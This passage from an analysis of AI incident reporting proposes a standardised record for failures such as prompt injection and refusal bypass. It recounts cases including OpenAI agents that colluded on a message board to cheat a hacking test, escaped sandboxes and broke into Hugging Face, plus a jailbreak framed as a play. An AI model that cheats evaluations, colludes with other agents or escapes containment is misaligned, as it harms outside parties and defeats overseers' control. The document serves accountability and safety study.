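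A shared scheme would need to include near misses in its counts, because a database that contains only harmful incidents can't show whether a safeguard stopped 10 attacks or 10,000. This is one reason nobody can test OWASP's explanation for the low number of recorded injections. Preserved logs and better tracing would also help establish whether an agent acted on a stranger's text. But if governments receive many more reports, they will need a consistent way to sort them.

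### A proposed minimal record

The record below draws on the cases discussed so far. No standards body has adopted or tested it. Each field is included because leaving it out produced a misleading figure in at least one of those cases.

| Field | What to enter | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the attack text | User, developer, outsider, another agent, nobody or unknown | A user's jailbreak and a stranger's injection become one number |
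| Channel | Chat, email, web page, tool result or other | Nobody can tell which door to close |
| Rule broken, and whose | For example, the laboratory's content policy or the developer's word limit | A broken word limit counts the same as a bypassed refusal |
| Outcome | What the system wrote or did | Leaked mail and rude text have equal weight |
| Party harmed | User, developer, someone outside the conversation or nobody | A buyer can't estimate its own losses |
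| Access and tools | What the agent could read and do | A result for a chatbot passes for one about an email agent |
| Attempts and denominator | How many tries, out of how many opportunities | Ten successes in 20 tries look like ten in a million |
| Judge | Who or what decided that the event was a failure, with known error rates | Strict and lenient tests look comparable |
| Safeguards active | Filters, permission checks, system prompt | Results for a model pass for results for a product |
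| Who can fix it | Laboratory, developer, user or several | The report goes to someone who can't help |

Every record also needs an event number, the product version and several dates. Hoefer describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. With a single date field, one clerk could count the event in the third quarter and another in the fourth. The gap between the dates also measures how well a company watches its agents, which a count of incidents can't do.

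The scheme has no field for the three failure names, because a program can work them out from the answers. For example, an event with "outsider" as the author and "email" as the channel is a third-party injection, even if its remaining answers mean that other names also apply.

Storing the facts separately from the names makes disagreements between taxonomies much less harmful. One analyst can apply OWASP's broad definition of prompt injection to the same records that another analyzes using Willison's narrower one. They will get different totals, but a reader can trace the whole difference to the definitions. If only the totals are published, nobody can convert one scheme's numbers into another's.

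The reporting form has to allow "unknown" as an answer. A company that finds a customer list on a criminal website may learn that its assistant leaked the list but never find the email that caused the leak. If the form requires an answer about who wrote the attack, whoever fills it in will guess, probably based on whatever attack has been in the news.

### Two emails and a break-in

Two events from the email assistant, again with invented details, show how the record works in simple cases. The break-in at Hugging Face is a real event that is much harder to fit into the record.

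In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, with each agent in its own sandbox, an isolated test environment. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) summarises the outside reviewers' findings for 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. This cheating led to an attack on Hugging Face, which 700 agents joined. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

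| Field | Newsletter at the top | Cruel message as a play | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the attack text | A shop | The user | No outsider; OpenAI's agents wrote to one another |
| Channel | Email | Chat | An unauthorised message board |
| Rule broken, and whose | The user's and developer's control of the summary | The laboratory's content policy | OpenAI's limits on the test; Hugging Face's control of its own systems |
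| Outcome | An advertisement came first | Abusive text | Agents broke into another company |
| Party harmed | The user, slightly | The colleague | Hugging Face |
| Access and tools | Could read mail, could not send it | None needed | Hacking test, with sandboxes that failed to contain the agents |
| Attempts and denominator | 5,000 emails; number of assistants that read them unknown | Succeeded on the third try | About 700 agents, of roughly 1,200 on the board |
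| Judge | The developer's analyst | A reviewer at the laboratory | OpenAI, with outside reviewers |
| Safeguards active | None for summaries | Ordinary safety training | Isolation, which failed |
| Who can fix it | The developer | The laboratory | OpenAI; Hugging Face for its own defences |

The newsletter is a third-party injection, and the cruel message is a refusal bypass. These names fit the break-in less well. No outsider planted anything, so it was not a third-party injection. Some of the agents may have committed hierarchy violations if they followed other agents' messages against OpenAI's instructions. But an agent that proposed the attack unprompted had no lower-ranked instruction to follow. It did something nobody had asked for, like the coding agent that deleted a database during a freeze.

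The federal definition of a control incident fits better, but it has a gap. Suppose one agent suggests an attack and 699 others read the suggestion and join in. If the first agent counts as an adversarial source, the other 699 were acting on its instructions, so only the first took part in a control incident. The three agencies surely didn't intend this. Counting the group as a single event avoids the problem, but the definition will still need a sentence on agents that instruct one another.

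A shared scheme therefore needs a fourth category, which could take the name "uninstructed action" from the federal definition. It should be counted separately, because adding it to the three kinds of attack would repeat the mistake of combining failures with different causes. A filter for hostile emails, for example, does not stop an agent that misbehaves without receiving one. Failures without an attacker are not new. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker.

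The break-in also shows how much a count depends on the unit. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had believed only one or two agents were responsible, and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An analyst could reasonably count one incident, 700 attackers or tens of thousands of suspicious messages. If a database counted agents, a single week at one company would make 2026 look like a catastrophic year.

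Even the 700 comes from an investigation whose scope OpenAI set. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total and that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The record should include the period that investigators examined, because a longer one might contain more agents, though none of this suggests that the number is wrong.

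### One event, several names, separate rates

Each event should count once in the total, even if several names apply to it. An event is one attacker's campaign against one weakness in one product, or one failure that the weakness causes without an attacker. The shop's newsletter is one event with 5,000 attempts. If a second shop copies the trick, there are two events but one flaw to repair.

Suppose a database contains 100 events:

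| Names that apply | Events |
|---|---|
| Refusal bypass only | 50 |
| Injection and hierarchy violation | 25 |
| Hierarchy violation only | 15 |
| All three | 10 |
| Total | 100 |

Refusal bypass applies to 60 events, injection to 35 and hierarchy violation to 50. These counts add up to 145, which overstates the number of events by almost half because some events are counted more than once. Publishing a count for each combination prevents this error. It also shows that 10 of the 35 injections got past a refusal, which can't be seen from the three separate counts. A laboratory could have helped to prevent those ten by strengthening its safety training.

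Test results should go in a separate table from incidents, because 5,000 emails in a campaign are not comparable to 5,000 attempts in a laboratory. The test table should list the success rate, attempt budget and judge separately for each class of attack. For deployed systems, a count of incidents can be converted to a rate only if the company also reports exposure, such as the number of outside emails its assistants read that month.

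A company can still publish a total if it also publishes the weights and the separate rates. A buyer who expects a different mix of attacks can then recompute the total for its own system, as in the earlier example of the bank and the public chatbot.

### Objections

Companies will have fair grounds to object to more paperwork. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* calls the EU's proposed template extensive and the deadlines short, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that fail to comply. Ten more fields would be too much for a minor event such as a rude reply. Several of the fields, such as tools, safeguards and who can fix a problem, change only when the product does, so a company could fill them in once per version. For minor events, it could publish monthly counts by class and examine a random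 sample in full. A complete record for each event would be necessary only when the harm was serious or the attack was new. Small developers would still find this harder than large laboratories would, and software that fills in the technical fields from the application's logs would help them most.

A more serious worry is that the records would help attackers, which is also why companies keep some details out of their system cards. Even without the attack text, an entry showing that emails can take over an assistant when no filter is active would help attackers choose a target. MLCommons withheld its prompts, its code and each model's results by hazard, but kept the full evidence for authorised auditors. A reporting scheme could similarly publish class totals, give investigators the complete records, and release details about a product only after its maker has fixed the flaw. For models with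 downloadable weights, some details may have to stay confidential permanently, because nobody can update the copies that people already have.

People may also fill in the same form differently. Cisco stopped separating jailbreaks from injections partly because it expected its own researchers to disagree. MLCommons has some evidence of such disagreement from nine reviewers who rated the same 40 answers. Their agreement was high on whether an answer was unsafe (0.88), but lower on whether it treated the behaviour as acceptable (0.54) and whether it gave usable help (0.63). People can apparently agree that an answer is unsafe but disagree about why, which is a problem for a scheme that depends on recording the reason.

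The sensible response is to measure the disagreement before publishing any counts. Clerks from several companies could independently complete the record for the same 200 events, and the organisers could report how well they agreed on each field. The simple percentage of matching answers is not enough. Suppose that two clerks each call 90 of 100 events refusal bypasses and the other 10 injections, and that they agree on 90 events. They could have agreed on 82 by chance, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

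κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The clerks' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. At least one clerk saw an injection in 15 events, but they agreed on only five of them. A database that relied on either clerk would have a fairly good count of refusal bypasses and a dubious count of injections. If a field has low agreement, the organisers should rewrite its instructions or stop publishing totals based on it.

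Even if neutral clerks agree on how to classify incidents, companies may prefer the more flattering answer. Under the federal definition, a company whose agent breaks into someone's server has a reason to find that planted text caused it, because the event then looks mainly like the work of a criminal rather than a sign that the company's own model ignores its limits. A company that worries more about its reputation for security may instead describe an injection as misuse by a customer. Hoefer points out that candid reports also help plaintiffs and prosecutors by showing what a company knew and when.

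Mislabeling an incident is somewhat harder when the form asks for facts instead of a category. A company that has entered "outsider" as the author and "email" as the channel can't easily call the event misuse, and entering "user" would be a false statement that the logs could disprove. This works only if the logs survive and somebody outside the company can read them. GovAI's proposals on preserving data, independent investigation and legal protection for early reports would all help. The EU has taken a small step in this direction. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company about the regulator, but a customer who lost data can still sue.

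Any set of categories will become outdated. The 2021 analysis that Brennen cites predates the term "prompt injection" by a year, and even in 2024 it would have seemed odd for a reporting form to include agents that recruit one another through a message board. Cisco and OWASP have both reused old codes for new categories, which makes a change in definitions look like a trend. A shared scheme should never reuse a code, and every published count should state which version of the definitions it uses. When the definitions change, the organisers can apply both versions to one year's records and publish the two sets of totals side by side. They can do this only if the records contain the underlying facts, because an old entry that says only "jailbreak" doesn't give them enough information to reclassify it.
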